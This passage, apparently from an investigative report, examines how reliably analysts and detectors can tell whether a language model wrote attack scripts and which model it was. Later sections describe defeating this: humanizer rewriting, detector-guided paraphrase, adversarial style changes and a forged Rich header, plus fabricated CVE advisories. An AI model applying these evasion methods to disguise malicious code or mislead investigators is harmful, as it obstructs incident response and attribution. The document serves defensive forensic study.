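Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) extended Droid into *AICD Bench*, a harder benchmark with two million samples, 77 models and nine languages. They trained a range of detectors on contest code. The detectors' average macro F1 was 0.63 on contest code in familiar languages. It fell to 0.42 on contest code in new languages, and to 0.20 on code from research or general software in familiar languages. On the whole test, a program that always answered "human" would have scored 0.44, higher than any of these detectors.

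This bears directly on incident work, because a tool for breaking into servers has little in common with a contest solution.

### Asking a chatbot

Huntress staff asked an AI whether AI had written a script. Berdichevsky and colleagues tried the same approach on 100,000 contest programs, using general language models with no special training for the task. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 1,810 of the 52,305 model-written programs and 180 of the 47,695 human-written ones. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9, the same as the docstrings in the invented example. But Qwen missed 97% of the model-written programs, so a negative result is practically worthless as evidence.

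Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, flagged 64% of the model-written programs but also 29% of the human-written ones, so it was only 2.2 times as likely to flag a model-written program as a human-written one. An analyst can't tell how much weight to give a model's "yes" without knowing that model's error rates on similar code. Both models are well behind the current leaders, which may do better.

### When a person and a model both wrote the code

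Most detectors classify code as either human-written or model-written, but attackers can edit a model's code or ask a model to finish their own. *AICD Bench* tests detectors separately on this kind of mixed code. The best detector labelled 58% of it as entirely AI-written and only 39% as mixed. Skurla and colleagues also found mixed code the hardest category, and their detector most often misclassified it as purely machine-written.

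Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, tested whether detectors can find the model-written parts of a file. They took real Python files from before language models were common, had three models rewrite anywhere from a tenth of a file to all of it, and recorded whether a human or a model wrote each line. The better of the two detectors reached an F1 score of 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for longer passages.

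In an intrusion, which parts of the code a model wrote can matter more than whether it wrote any. A criminal might write an exploit by hand and ask a chatbot to add documentation and a help menu. A detector that labels the whole file as AI-written would be wrong about the exploit, which is the only harmful part. An analyst who relies on docstrings could make the same mistake.

### Malicious code and expert judgement

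No published study appears to have tested these detectors on malicious code. Neither Droid nor *AICD Bench* has a malware category, and their filters remove much of what makes malware distinctive. Both exclude code that is very short, very long or impossible to parse, and both require documentation in English. But Talos found a Chinese-speaking group's tools, and AWS described a Russian-speaking intruder. A detector that has never been exposed to comments in Chinese or Russian could make errors that none of these tests would reveal.

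There also seems to be no published study of how often experienced malware analysts judge AI authorship correctly. This is a serious gap, since nearly all attributions in real incidents rest on such judgements. Outsiders can't compare Google's or Talos's stated confidence with a track record.

A test would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect several hundred malicious scripts known to have been written by people, models or both, and ask analysts to judge who wrote each one without seeing its filename or knowing where it came from. The human scripts would have to include recent ones, because analysts might otherwise infer human authorship from a script's age. Researchers could then calculate a likelihood ratio for an expert's judgment that a model wrote a script, and compare the analysts' stated confidence with how often they were right.

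### Why human code looks machine-written

Careful programmers and people who copy tutorials are the most obvious sources of false alarms, because their code follows the same conventions as a model's. Automatic formatters, which many programmers run whenever they save a file, also cause false alarms. They standardize spacing and line breaks, so neat layout may reflect a setting in the author's editor.

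Detectors also treat explanatory comments inconsistently. In *AICD Bench*, words typical of explanations often pushed detectors towards wrongly labelling human code as AI-written. Chauhan and Nur report the opposite error. GPT-4 wrote a short function with a comment at nearly every step, and their detector mistook it for a tutorial written by a person. The detector also labelled a very concise human function as machine-written because it had no comments. Whether a comment suggests AI authorship depends on which human code it is compared with, because contest programmers, tutorial authors and criminals write very different amounts of explanation.

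Some false alarms have no visible cause. Orel and colleagues found human-written programs in *AICD Bench* that every detector misclassified as AI, but no AI-written programs that every detector missed. When they read the human programs, they saw no boilerplate, wordy comments or odd names. The programs were unlike the human code in the training data. Several detectors can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

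Studies of the code itself disagree too. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes AI code as more repetitive than human code, with unused constructs and leftover debugging. Mao and colleagues found that, in real projects, 27.6% of lines in human files were duplicates, compared with 14.3% in AI files, mostly because people copied code between files. The two studies may be measuring different kinds of repetition. Google treated repeated code as a tell in LONGSTREAM, but analysts can't assume that it indicates AI authorship in every case.

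The labels in the test data are also uncertain. Droid includes code that programmers published after AI assistants became popular, so some of its "human" samples may be partly AI-written. Orel and colleagues therefore discarded the 7% of human samples that their detector classified with the least confidence. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but it could also remove human code that looks machine-written, and a forensic detector needs to be trained on such code.

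### What base rate should an investigator use?

The share of public code that models write is hard to measure because most model-written code is unlabelled. Mao and colleagues found 19,816 files on GitHub by searching for comments that credit a model, but this method misses unlabelled files. Surveys measure how many people use AI tools rather than how much code the tools write. Patterson and colleagues note that 76% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2024 survey were using AI in their development work or planned to.

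In most incidents, the base rate an investigator needs is the share of similar scripts, by similar intruders, that models wrote. Even a good figure for public code wouldn't provide that. The closest figure so far is Talos's 3% for the files on UAT-10147's server. But Talos used tells to reach that figure, so it leaves out any AI-written file without obvious tells.

As the base rate of AI authorship rises, attributing a script to AI becomes more reliable but less useful. If models write 80% of attack scripts, an investigator can call any script AI-written without opening it and have an 80% chance of being right. A tell with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises that probability to 97%. But when AI use is that common, it does little to distinguish one intruder from another.

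The likelihood ratio may also shrink, because people who learn to program from chatbots may pick up a chatbot's style. If detailed docstrings spread from 10% to 30% of human-written scripts, their ratio falls from 9 to 3.

### Unit 42's 405 samples

Counts of "AI malware" can't supply a base rate either, because they often combine very different things. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 files from public malware collections, published research and Palo Alto Networks' own analysis service. It includes any file with a connection to AI, whether a model had written the file, the file called on a model, or the attackers had merely put "ChatGPT" in the filename.

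Only 12 of the 405, or 3%, had turned up on customers' computers. Unit 42 sorted the rest into three groups:

- demonstrations by researchers, including ransomware that asked for payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money;
- files that companies had submitted to test their own defences;
- ordinary malware posing as an AI product.

The 12 are also a mixture. Seven are versions of the ransomware program FunkSec, and several researchers believe its developer wrote it partly with a model. Unit 42 adds that the developer built seven versions in six days, which it takes as a sign of AI, but a programmer can change a setting and recompile several times in an afternoon. Another of the 12 is a fake recipe application, and Unit 42 included a further file because it came with AI-themed bait, but neither fact is evidence of who wrote the code.

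The study is a good warning against assuming that every sample was used in an attack, but its conclusion is too broad. The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, 14 months before the date in the title, so they can't show what attackers were doing in 2026, when Google found the zero-day exploit and Unit 42 itself described TuxBot. They also cover only Palo Alto Networks customers, so a file that never appeared there may have done damage elsewhere.

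Unit 42 treats wordy debugging messages as a sign of research code because, it says, no working attacker would leave them switched on. But Kaye treats well-written log messages as a possible sign of AI assistance. A criminal who runs a model's code without editing it could leave such messages in, and Unit 42 might then mistake a real attack for a demonstration.

Palo Alto Networks sells the products that, according to the report, blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer. Most companies that publish AI attributions have a similar commercial interest. Reports of AI attacks attract attention, but reports that existing products stop those attacks reassure buyers, so the incentive is not always to exaggerate.

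This affects which cases become public. A security company has much more reason to write about a script that looks like a chatbot's work than about one that doesn't, so the number of published cases is very weak evidence of how common chatbot-like scripts are. The findings can still be true, and these companies often have evidence that nobody else can collect.

### When the official record is invented

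An analyst can look up a script's CVE identifier to check whether it was invented, but this works only if the catalogue's entries describe real flaws. In July 2026, dozens of entries described flaws that did not exist.

A new GitHub account published a batch of security advisories, many of them for SQLite, a widely used database program. The reported flaws received CVE identifiers, and the National Vulnerability Database listed several as critical. Researchers at JFrog, a software security company, then examined the account's 55 advisories. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reported that 54 were complete fabrications and that the other described a real bug but included unverified details.

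Berger explains the checks for six of them. One advisory, with a severity score of 9.8, attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist in the version it named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. JFrog also built the affected versions and ran the attack code from the advisories, and nothing crashed. A post on the SQLite User Forum (2026) gives some independent support, since its author looked at a random selection of the entries and found none that were valid.

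The evidence that a model wrote the advisories is weaker than the evidence that they are false. Berger relied partly on GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. In Droid's tests, GPTZero recognised only 53% of human code as human. It may do better on advisories, which are mostly prose, but Berger gives no error rate. The missing functions resemble the invented packages that models recommend, but a person who wanted credit for discovering flaws could also have made them up.

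A match in the database therefore does not show that a detail is genuine. Suppose an attacker's script had cited one of these flaws in late July, with its score of 9.8. An analyst would have found the identifier and the score in an official source and concluded that the metadata was not invented. The model that wrote the script might have looked the entry up, or the attacker might have copied it.

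Looking up the identifier would also have given a different answer within days. Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE, which runs the catalogue, seemed to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis. An analyst who checked after that would find a rejected entry and might conclude that the script's author had invented the flaw, when the author had trusted an official record. If the rejection covered all 55 advisories, it also removed the entry for the one real bug.

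Investigators should record when they looked up an identifier and check what the catalogue contained when the script was written. To find out whether the flaw exists, they have to compare the description with the software, as JFrog did.

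## Can the tells identify the model or the person using it?

Knowing that a model wrote a script does not reveal which model wrote it or who requested it. Investigators want to identify the model partly to learn which provider might hold records, and the person because a model cannot be held responsible for an attack.

### How a classifier learns to tell models apart

Researchers give several models the same programming tasks and label each answer with the model that wrote it. They train a classifier on most of the answers and test it on the rest. The classifier learns differences that recur from task to task. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, found that Claude preferred longer variable names and that ChatGPT wrote the fewest comments. To pad a number with zeros, Claude and DeepSeek tended to call the Python function `zfill`, while ChatGPT and Qwen tended to use a formatting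 code. Each clue is weak, but a classifier can combine many of them.

The classifier typically gives each candidate model a probability of having written a new file, and the probabilities add up to 100%. It has no "none of these" option unless its designers added one.

In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on C programs. They wrote 300 task templates, such as sorting a list of a given length, and varied the details to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models produced 32,000 programs that compiled. The main test used five of the models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. The best classifier identified the right model 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In a separate test, it distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, a closely related model, 97.6% of the time.

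Comments supplied much of the information. When the researchers removed them, a simpler classifier's accuracy on the five models fell from 92.7% to 85.5%.

The test was easier than it looks. Each model wrote about 13 programs per template, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so most test programs probably closely resembled programs in the training set. The researchers also tested the classifier on some programs from new templates, but reported its confidence (99% and 100%) instead of its accuracy.

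Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by reserving 228 tasks for testing. Their classifier chose between Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, and was right 92.7% of the time on code without comments and 98.4% on code with them. When it was trained on C, Go and Java and tested on Python, its accuracy fell to 69.7% without comments and 93.5% with them. A model's commenting style seems to carry over between languages better than its coding style.

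Accuracy also depends on the number of candidate models. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, used 50,000 JavaScript programs from 20 models. Accuracy was 95.8% for five OpenAI models and between 86% and 88.5% for all 20, depending on the training run. Shortening all the names in the code lowered the five-model figure only to 90.0%, and removing comments and spacing had nearly the same effect, so some of a model's style lies in how its programs are organised. Accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points on 500 programs written for new tasks.

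### When the real author is not on the list

All these experiments used a closed set of candidates, as did the early tests on human programmers. An investigator usually faces an open set, because the script may come from a model the classifier was not trained on.

In the museum case, the agent ran on Plover but the investigator blamed Heron. A classifier trained on Heron and four other models, but not on Plover, would also have to name the wrong model, and might do so with great confidence. If it is right 95% of the time about models it was trained on, but 40% of attack scripts come from other models, it will name the right model in only 57% of cases (95% of the remaining 60%).

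New models appear so often that a classifier will normally face scripts from models it wasn't trained on. Bisztray and colleagues' eight models were all available by mid-2025, so a classifier trained on them would have little chance of naming the source of a script written in late 2026. Bisztray's and Tihanyi's teams both acknowledge that they tested only closed sets. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that most attribution research also uses closed sets, and that a single accuracy score is little guide to what happens as the candidates become more alike.

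In *AICD Bench*, Orel and colleagues tested how well detectors could assign code to one of 11 model families or to a human author. The best detector's macro F1 was only 0.33. On average, the detectors scored 0.15 on code from models they had trained on and 0.05 on code from new models from the same families. These averages include some very weak detectors, and the researchers were not trying to build the best possible one. But the drop suggests that a family's style does not reliably carry over to its next model.

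The best detector recognised 81% of the code from OpenAI's models, perhaps because the benchmark included only two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It recognised 7% of DeepSeek's code and attributed more than half of Gemini's code to Gemma, another Google model family. If Google relied on style to judge that Gemini had not written the zero-day exploit, that misattribution gives little reason to trust the judgement.

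Even when the model families are known, high accuracy can be meaningless. Chauhan and Nur trained a classifier to choose between human authors and ten model families, and it was right 88.4% of the time. But people had written 88.4% of the code, so a program that always answered "human" would be just as accurate. That program would have a macro F1 of about 0.085, and the classifier scored 0.086. Giving more weight to the rare families during training raised the classifier's score to 0.345, which is still poor.

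A classifier can reject unknown authors if it measures how closely a file resembles each known model's output and requires a minimum resemblance. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested this on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, usually with a written description. The classifier identified five known coding agents well, with a macro F1 of 0.84. Ghaleb then tested it on agents left out of its training. Given one pull request from a left-out agent and one from a known agent, it rated the left-out agent's as less familiar about 84% of the time. This is much better than chance, but too unreliable to settle an individual case.

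AgenTag got nearly all of its information from pull request descriptions and commit messages, and very little from the code itself. Intruders don't normally submit pull requests to their victims, so investigators would have to look for similar prose in README files, attack guides or the notes that agents pass from one session to the next. Nobody seems to have tested a classifier on that material.

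Fine-tuned models, which someone has trained further for a particular purpose, may be especially hard to flag as unknown. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) found that its classifier often recognised images from unknown generators as unfamiliar, but confidently attributed images from fine-tuned versions to a related model it had been trained to identify. If the same is true of code, the output of a criminal's fine-tuned copy of an open model would look like the original model's. Investigators would at least identify the right model family, but there may be no provider to ask for records, because anyone can run an open model on their own computer.

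Style also depends on what the user asked for and on the model's settings. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing models and their output, therefore concludes that such fingerprints are best treated as probabilistic evidence. That evidence can be strong for a few known models doing similar tasks, but no study has shown that it works reliably on a script from an unknown source.

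### Asking the model

Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a script does not reliably identify the model. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) found that commercial models recognised their own solutions between 49% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, after correcting for how readily each model claimed authorship. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, their success closely followed how often their solution was the longer one. When asked which of two solutions a named model had written, they did well on some pairs and were consistently wrong on others.

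After the researchers removed comments, docstrings and distinctive names from the code, the models' answers were mostly no better than chance. A trained classifier could still separate most pairs, so the code often still contained distinguishing information that the models failed to use.

A live agent is easier to identify than a file because it can answer questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) disguised multiple-choice questions with no right answer as the checks websites use to keep out bots. When asked to choose a colour of the rainbow, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked red in all 20 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna always picked blue. Ten such questions identified the right model among 25 candidates 99% of the time.

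Yan and colleagues present this as something a hostile website could do to a visiting agent, but defenders could put the same questions in a decoy system. They would have to ask them during the intrusion and would need reference answers from every model they wanted to recognise.

### Traces of a particular product

Traces left by an AI product can point to a source more directly than style can. The `[citation:N]` markers in Arctic Wolf's samples match the format of DeepSeek's web search, which gives investigators a specific reason to suspect that service that they wouldn't get from a classifier's report that the code looks 70% like DeepSeek's.

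Coding agents also leave traces. Claude Code submits changes under the developer's own account but can add a line that reads "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Ghaleb reports that this line appeared in all 458 of the Claude Code pull requests in the dataset and in 0.2% of those from other agents. The first figure is circular because the dataset's creators used the line to find Claude Code's work. The second is more informative because it shows that the line rarely appears in other agents' work. In an earlier study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), Ghaleb's classifier used measurements such as message length and comment density and recognised only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

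Residue identifies a product, but not always the model behind it. Cursor and GitHub Copilot, for example, let users choose between models from different companies. DeepSeek's markers do not show which version of its model wrote the code, and another service could produce the same markers if it gave the model the same instructions for citing sources.

A filename such as `deepseek_tool.py` is weaker evidence than either kind of residue. A person may have chosen it because the program calls DeepSeek when it runs, because the name is famous, or because it makes the file look harmless. In deepseek_rootkit, the name recurs throughout the program, so it is less likely to be an accidental leftover and could be the malware's brand. The name is also inaccurate, since Arctic Wolf found that bugs prevented the program from working as a rootkit.

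### Does AI hide the attacker?

Malware analysts have traditionally used coding habits to connect attacks and to judge an attacker's skill. Arctic Wolf argues that AI makes both harder. If a state-backed group and a beginner use the same model, their programs will have the same comments, layout and ways of solving problems. A beginner's code may look more professional, and a skilled group's code may lose the quirks that analysts recognised it by.

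This is plausible, but Arctic Wolf gives no measurements to support it. A proper test would compare how well analysts attribute malware written with and without AI assistance.

Arctic Wolf linked about 1.4% of its 22,331 files, or roughly 310, to known advanced groups or financially motivated criminals, and wrote that the rest came overwhelmingly from "unknown or lower-skill actors". But some of the unknown attackers may be skilled. Skilled groups may also remove comments and emojis, in which case Arctic Wolf's search rules would probably have missed their files. Readers also can't tell whether 1.4% is unusually low without the corresponding percentage for malware that shows no signs of AI.

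Arctic Wolf also found that AI-assisted malware falls into recognisable groups according to the human language in its comments, variable names and messages. This is compatible with the argument that AI hides the attacker, because the two findings concern different parts of the code. The layout comes mostly from the model, whereas the language usually comes from the person, because a chatbot tends to answer in the language of the request. Russian samples, for example, combined Russian comments with headings in capital letters that matched DeepSeek's style.

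| Language | Skill | Typical malware | How the attackers used AI | Arctic Wolf's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | High | Control panels for rent, ransomware, remote-access tools run through Telegram | To design the program, with prompts in Russian | High |
| English | Low to high | Password stealers, programs that crash computers, theft from gamers | To outline programs, some of which could not work | Medium |
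| Portuguese, linked to Brazil | Low to medium | Partly working stealers | To request unrealistic malware, with many emojis | High |
| Turkish | Medium | Tools for testing whether malware evades antivirus software | To write one module at a time | High |
| Indonesian | Low to medium | Tools for attacking and defacing websites | To build frameworks with several modules | High |
| Chinese | Medium to high | Malware for cloud servers | To research techniques and plan in Chinese | Medium |

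Arctic Wolf does not say what its confidence levels refer to. "High" could apply to the language, the attackers' skill or the way they used AI. It inferred the Chinese group from its search rules, which may be why its confidence in that inference is only medium.

The groups are also too broad to identify anyone. Russian speakers live in many countries, and people everywhere write prompts in English. A criminal can ask the model for comments in another language. At best, the language of the comments narrows the search, as Arabic or Hindi text did in older malware. The Cloud Atlas case showed how misleading such text can be.

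Older ways of linking files still work on some AI-assisted malware. Arctic Wolf found several versions of a password stealer called NyxStealer that shared a code base and a working folder called `nyx-local`, and sent stolen data through Discord. The code looked partly model-written, but the developers had revised it over six generations. The shared code and unusual folder name are good evidence that the versions are related. They do not identify the developers, and since NyxStealer is a commercial product, the person who used it in an attack may not have written any of it.

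### Does a programmer's own style survive?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a classifier can still recognise programmers after they start using AI. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* comes close, but it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to disguise who wrote a program, not to provide ordinary assistance. Other researchers have studied whether different people's code becomes more alike when they use AI, which would make individuals harder to distinguish.

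Studies of whether AI makes code more uniform have had mixed results. In an experiment reported in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), solutions that programmers wrote with a model's help were more similar to one another than solutions written without it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined tens of thousands of entries to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, over six years. It concluded that AI makes the surface form of code more uniform, but not necessarily the underlying approach. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) found no consistent trend, because the result depended on the programming language and on how the researchers represented the code.

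For an investigator, the Kaggle result would mean that names and layout are now less useful for recognising a person, while the choice of method may still help. But competitors have a reason to look for an original approach, and a criminal who accepts the first working answer may contribute much less to the choice of method.

Group habits seem to survive to some extent. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compared how programmers on GitHub name things in six programming languages. Newer projects had less varied naming styles than older ones, but in five of the six languages, projects whose owners were close in the network of collaborators still had more similar names than projects whose owners were farther apart. This resembles Arctic Wolf's finding that attackers' communities remain visible in AI-assisted malware. The similarity in names may also arise because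 people choose collaborators whose style they already share.

AI may even give a group new coding habits. Many coding agents follow a file of standing instructions, such as how to name things or which libraries to use. If several attackers share such a file, their agents' code may share features that neither the model nor any one programmer would produce alone. An analyst could use those features to link attacks, but they could also appear in the code of anyone else who copied the instructions.

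## How easily can the tells be removed or faked?

Many tells disappear unintentionally when programmers reformat, shrink or compile code. Malware authors also use obfuscation toolkits, which Kaye told Zorz she still sees regularly. These toolkits are mainly meant to hide what a program does, but they can also hide signs of its author.

| What happens to the code | What usually goes | What usually stays |
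|---|---|---|
| An automatic formatter tidies it | Spacing and line breaks | Comments, docstrings, names, structure |
| A minifier shrinks it, as is common for web pages | Comments and layout, often variable names | Messages, most of the structure |
| A compiler turns it into machine instructions | Comments, layout, most variable names | Printed messages, logical errors, some structure |
| Another model rewrites it | Wording, layout, some structure | Often the overall plan, now with the second model's habits |

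Mistakes are harder to remove on purpose than comments. Anyone can delete a docstring without understanding it, but correcting an invented severity score requires knowing that it is wrong. Mistakes that stop a program from working are an exception, because the author will notice them on the first run. Mistakes that don't break anything, like the false password label in TuxBot, are the most likely to survive.

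### What detectors lose when code is cleaned up

Layout matters less to detectors than to a human reader. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random model-written sample as more machine-like than a random human-written one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier that could see only spaces and line breaks scored 0.60. Standardising all the formatting lowered the full detector's score by only 0.035.

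Detectors can also work on code without comments. The method in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* infers a likely task for a program, then measures how predictable the code is given that task. On short Python exercises with the comments removed, it scored about 94 out of 100 on average, compared with 71 for a simpler method that ignored the task.

Some designers train their detectors to depend less on such features. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose training randomly removed comments from some samples and opening lines, where licence notices, imports and docstrings usually are, from others. A detector trained this way is harder to fool by deleting a header, and it also makes less use of the features that Google's analysts relied on.

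Tihanyi and colleagues changed the programs themselves before trying to identify which model had written them. With 20 candidate models, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.6% when they shortened all the names, and to 79.9% when they scrambled the code more thoroughly and then partly restored it. Accuracy may have stayed this high partly because models differ in how they pass values from one part of a program to another, which renaming doesn't affect. On a 0-to-1 scale of similarity in how they pass values, programs by the same model averaged 0.40, compared with 0.19 for programs by different models.

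These results show that evidence of authorship survives processing, but not that an existing detector would find it, because Tihanyi and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each version of the code. An investigator's classifier trained only on untouched programs might do much worse on scrambled ones.

Deliberate disguise is a harder test for detectors. For Droid, Orel and colleagues told some models to write like a human and trained others to prefer the human style, using 157,000 pairs of human and AI answers. They measured how much of the disguised code each detector caught.

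| Detector | Disguised AI code caught | Human code wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 10% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 48% | 16% |
| GPTSniffer | 49% | 35% |
| CoDet-M4 | 63% | 62% |
| Droid's larger detector | 92% | 2% |

GPTZero flagged human code at nearly five times the rate of disguised AI code, so a flag from it would have been evidence that a person wrote the program. CoDet-M4 flagged both at the same rate, so its result could not help tell them apart.

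Droid's own detector did far better because its training data included disguised code. But the test samples came from the same disguising methods as the training samples, and the specially trained models were fairly small. A new kind of disguise could lower the figure again, and defenders would need examples of it before they could catch up. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) has a similar result for small edits, where training on edited code greatly improved its detection.

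Disguising code can also break it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hide programmers' styles and found it difficult to keep the altered programs working. Current models are much better at avoiding this, but a criminal would still have to retest the malware after every rewrite.

### Rewriting guides, notes and e-mails

Attackers' guides, README files and phishing e-mails are prose, and researchers have studied disguising prose much more than disguising code. Simply asking a small model to make a text sound human often fails.

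In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a small model rewrote AI-generated texts three times, and a detector still caught 95% of them. The rewriting made verb choice more varied, though it was already more varied in the original AI texts than in the study's human writing. The rewriting also preserved only 13.1% of the events described in the originals, and losing that much content would make an attack guide useless.

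*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that light rewriting by a small model never made ChatGPT's answers harder to detect and sometimes made them easier to detect, probably because the small model added its own habits. Heavier rewriting, which removed numbered lists and formal transitions, only partly hid the answers from detectors. On one of the two collections of answers, every detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.857.

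Better tools succeed more often. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites research in which paraphrasing guided by a detector's scores evaded even robust detectors. Commercial "humanizers", which rewrite AI text to pass as human, can work too. After one humanizer rewrote the texts studied in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram gave recent texts an average score of only 0.03 to 0.04. Agreement between Pangram and GPTZero also fell from 0.54 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

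Other tests of Pangram were more favourable. *IdeaLens* (2026) averaged seven comparisons between clean AI texts and versions rewritten to evade detection. Pangram 4 caught 4.9 percentage points fewer of the rewritten texts, while another detector, EditLens-3B, caught 42.6 points fewer. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on peer reviews of scientific papers. Three open-source detectors classified every rewritten review as human, but Pangram labelled 44.6% of one set of AI-generated reviews as AI and another 48.2% as mixed. The studies used different texts and rewriting methods, and may have used different versions of Pangram, so no single number describes how robust it is.

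The IdeaLens detector, which looks for ideas typical of AI, lost 6.4 points, while a companion detector that judges the prose lost 10.6. If the same is true of incident evidence, a guide's recommendations may survive rewriting better than its wording.

Rewriting can also weaken detection when nobody is trying to hide anything. *ARB* (2026) cites an experiment in which detectors lost 12 to 13 points of accuracy on ChatGPT answers that had been translated, summarized or paraphrased. A criminal who translates a chatbot's guide for a colleague may accidentally make its origin harder to detect.

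None of these studies measured how well malware analysts do on disguised files. Analysts may be easier to fool than the best detectors, because many of the features analysts mention in reports, such as emojis and wordy comments, are easy to see and delete.

### Why published cases look careless

Investigators can publish only the cases of AI authorship they recognise, and they are much more likely to recognise a case if nobody has removed the tells. The published tells therefore describe careless users better than they describe AI users in general.

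Suppose models wrote 1,000 attack scripts, and the attackers left obvious tells in 300 and removed them from the other 700. If investigators identify 90% of the first group and 2% of the second as model-written, they find 270 scripts with obvious tells and 14 without. Obvious tells then appear in 95% of the scripts they identify, but in only 30% of all the model-written scripts.

This distorts the estimate whether or not a script has tells. If 10% of human-written scripts have similar features, an analyst relying on the published cases would calculate a likelihood ratio of 9.5, when the true ratio is 3. The error is even worse for a script with no tells. If models write 30% of scripts, the analyst would put the chance that a model wrote this one at only 2%, when it is actually 25%.

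The same effect makes AI users look less skilled than they are, which may partly explain why Arctic Wolf attributed most of the AI-assisted malware it examined to unknown or lower-skill actors.

Researchers could avoid this bias by starting with cases where evidence other than style shows that attackers used AI. Talos, for example, has prompt logs from attackers' machines. Matching the prompts to the finished scripts would show how many scripts still had tells when the attackers used them. No such count seems to be public, and it would also be biased, since attackers who leave prompt logs behind may also be careless about leaving tells such as docstrings in their scripts.

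### Do attackers bother?

Published cases suggest that many attackers don't remove the tells. TuxBot's developer left the model's reasoning in the source code, and UAT-10147 left thousands of files on an open server. Attackers gain little by removing tidy comments, which don't identify them. They have more reason to remove traces of a particular product, such as DeepSeek's citation markers, because investigators could use those to find a company that might hold records of the conversation.

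There is no good evidence that the publicity around Google's zero-day case in May 2026 changed this by telling criminals what analysts look for. The script that Huntress called AI-generated ran on 3 June, about three weeks after Google's report. Unit 42 described scripts with similar features in September, and Kaye told Zorz in November that she still sometimes comes across comments, log messages and emojis that suggest AI.

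But these are individual finds and impressions, which can't show whether tells became rarer. Some of the code may also be older than Google's report. Arctic Wolf's monthly counts would have been a useful start, but they end in February. To detect a change, researchers would need to run the same rules on all the new files in one collection each month and report both the matches and the total number of files. Even then, a decline could be due to changes in the models' output rather than attackers becoming more careful.

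Kaye, who investigates advertising fraud, has observed that campaigns that once used tens of apps now use hundreds, which look mass-produced or share technical features. Deleting comments would not remove this sign. Criminals can also mass-produce apps from templates without a model, so volume is weak evidence of AI authorship. But a fraudster can't hide the volume without giving up much of the advantage of using AI.

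### Olympic Destroyer and borrowed styles

Malware authors were planting false evidence well before AI tells existed. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Different analysts suspected North Korea, China and Russia.

One clue in the Olympic Destroyer malware seemed to point to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools add a block of data called the Rich header to a Windows program, listing the tools used to build it. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware. Researchers at Kaspersky Lab then found that the program was built with newer tools than its header listed. Whoever made the malware had copied the header to incriminate Lazarus. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks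 that included Olympic Destroyer.

The forged Rich header failed because it contradicted other evidence in the same file. It had been convincing because few people outside malware research knew about Rich headers, so analysts did not expect anyone to fake one. They can't assume the same of docstrings and emojis, which are widely known as signs of AI authorship.

A programmer's style can also be imitated. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code Using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) built a program that makes small changes to source code, such as replacing one kind of loop with another, without changing what the code does. It tries many sequences of changes, checks them against an attribution method, and keeps those that mislead the method most. On code from 204 programmers, it cut the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1%. It could also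 make one person's code look like another's.

Quiring and colleagues' attack required querying the attribution method repeatedly. An intruder can't query the analysts who will eventually read a script, but could query a public detector.

Imitating a model is much easier than imitating a person, because the model itself can produce the tells. If the museum's thief writes a script by hand and asks Heron to tidy and document it, the script will have Heron's real habits. An analyst would find no contradiction like the one in Olympic Destroyer, since Heron did write the comments.

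The thief could also use Heron to cover up Plover's style. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) provides some evidence for this, though in prose. When researchers used a model to paraphrase both human and AI texts, a detector's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. They concluded that a paraphrase reflects the paraphraser more than the original author. The detector could still partly separate the two groups, so some of the original style remained. Tihanyi and colleagues warn that "style spoofing" may also fool classifiers that identify which model wrote a program, but they did not test this.

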